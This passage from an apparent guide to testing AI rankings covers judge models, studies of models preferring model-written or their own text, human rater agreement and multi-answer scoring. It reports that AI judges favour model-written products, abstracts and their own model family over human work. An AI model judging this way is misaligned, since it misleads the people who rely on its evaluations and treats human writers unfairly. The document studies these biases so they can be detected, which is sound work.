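Most of the four-request test needs no grader, because software can calculate the correlations. A judge model can do the simple reading, such as finding the basis a reply names. The tester should still check a sample of the model's decisions against a person's, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* did before using a model to label the rest of its data. It is riskier to let a model decide which of two poems or product descriptions is better, because its own taste would affect the results.

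One known problem is that models tend to prefer things described in text that a model wrote. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) paired each human-written product description from a shopping site, and each human-written abstract of a scientific paper, with a version by a language model. Several models, including the two that had written these versions, then chose which product to buy or which paper to cite, with each pair shown in both orders.

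The models usually chose the item with the model-written text. In the study's final version (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), five models chose the products GPT-4 had described 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. The evidence is weaker for papers, because people in the 2024 version also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply write good abstracts. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, and shoppers might choose differently.

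*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 2025 data to test whether a model prefers its own writing or any model's. The same five models had written the texts and made the choices, so the paper could compare how often a model chose its own text over a person's with how often it chose another model's text over a person's.

| | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Difference, in points |
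|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three, models favoured their own text by 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the difference was at least as large as the real one. The models clearly share a preference for model-written text, but these data don't show that they favour their own.

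The reanalysis also shows that treating related answers as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Counting each choice separately made the overall preference for a model's own text look almost certain. But results varied about four times as much between combinations of writer and judge as they would if the choices were independent. The analysis should therefore count combinations instead of individual choices, and there were only 75 combinations.

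The study would probably have detected a five-point preference but could easily have missed a three-point one. It covers no model released after 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, though he used public data for the study.

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether models favour their own work, partly because it is hard to tell favouritism from a correct judgment that the work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing how often a judge backs its own poor answer with how often it backs an equally poor one by another model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and, according to Żatuchin's review, found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

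The same review reports that judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, though no judge scored its own answers. University of Maryland (2026) describes research suggesting that models screening job applicants may prefer résumés they wrote themselves. It is therefore sensible to choose a judge from a different family than the model under test. But neither this nor a panel of judges from several companies corrects for a taste that all the families share.

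### When to use human raters

Human raters should grade any comparison that mixes human and model writing, such as a user's poem against an AI's. They should also grade whether a ranking was useful and whether feedback on someone's work was fair. A personal ranking should be graded by the person it is for, because a panel of strangers can report only the consensus of their own tastes.

People's judgments also need checking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test in which models choose between proposals for AI safety research. To build it, experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Before the discussion, two researchers who hadn't talked to each other agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After it, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some of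 the early disagreement came from misreading, which the discussion could correct.

The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that people agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points.

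Keeping only clear cases makes sense when a test needs a right answer, but it removes the pairs on which informed people disagree. Those pairs are often the most important ones in a test of subjective rankings, so the tester should keep them and score them differently.

### When several answers are acceptable

A common way to score a disputed case is to ask each rater for one answer and treat the majority's as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose ten people see the request "rank these five ramen shops" with three lists, each labelled with its basis. These numbers are invented:

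| List | Raters who think it is the best answer | Raters who find it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| User's taste | 6 | 9 |
| Critics' order | 4 | 8 |
| Model's own preference | 0 | 1 |

If only the majority's list counts as correct, the critics' list and the model's own both score zero. If the score is the share of raters who accept a list, the majority's list scores 0.9, the critics' 0.8 and the model's own 0.1. The second method is better because a model that gives the critics' order has made a reasonable choice, and training it to avoid that choice would achieve little.

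Forcing people to choose can also make a judge model look worse than it is. Suppose a rater and a judge both find the same two lists acceptable. If each has to name one, they may pick different ones, and the tester will record a disagreement that doesn't exist. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic, which isn't a matter of taste but is also something people disagree about. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

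Two rankings can also be equally good when some items are nearly tied. Suppose five shops make ten pairs, and in two of those pairs the critics' scores are too close to show which shop is better. The tester can leave those two out and count how many of the other eight the model puts in the right order. A model that gets seven right scores 88%, and it isn't marked down for putting B above C when the critics can hardly tell them apart.
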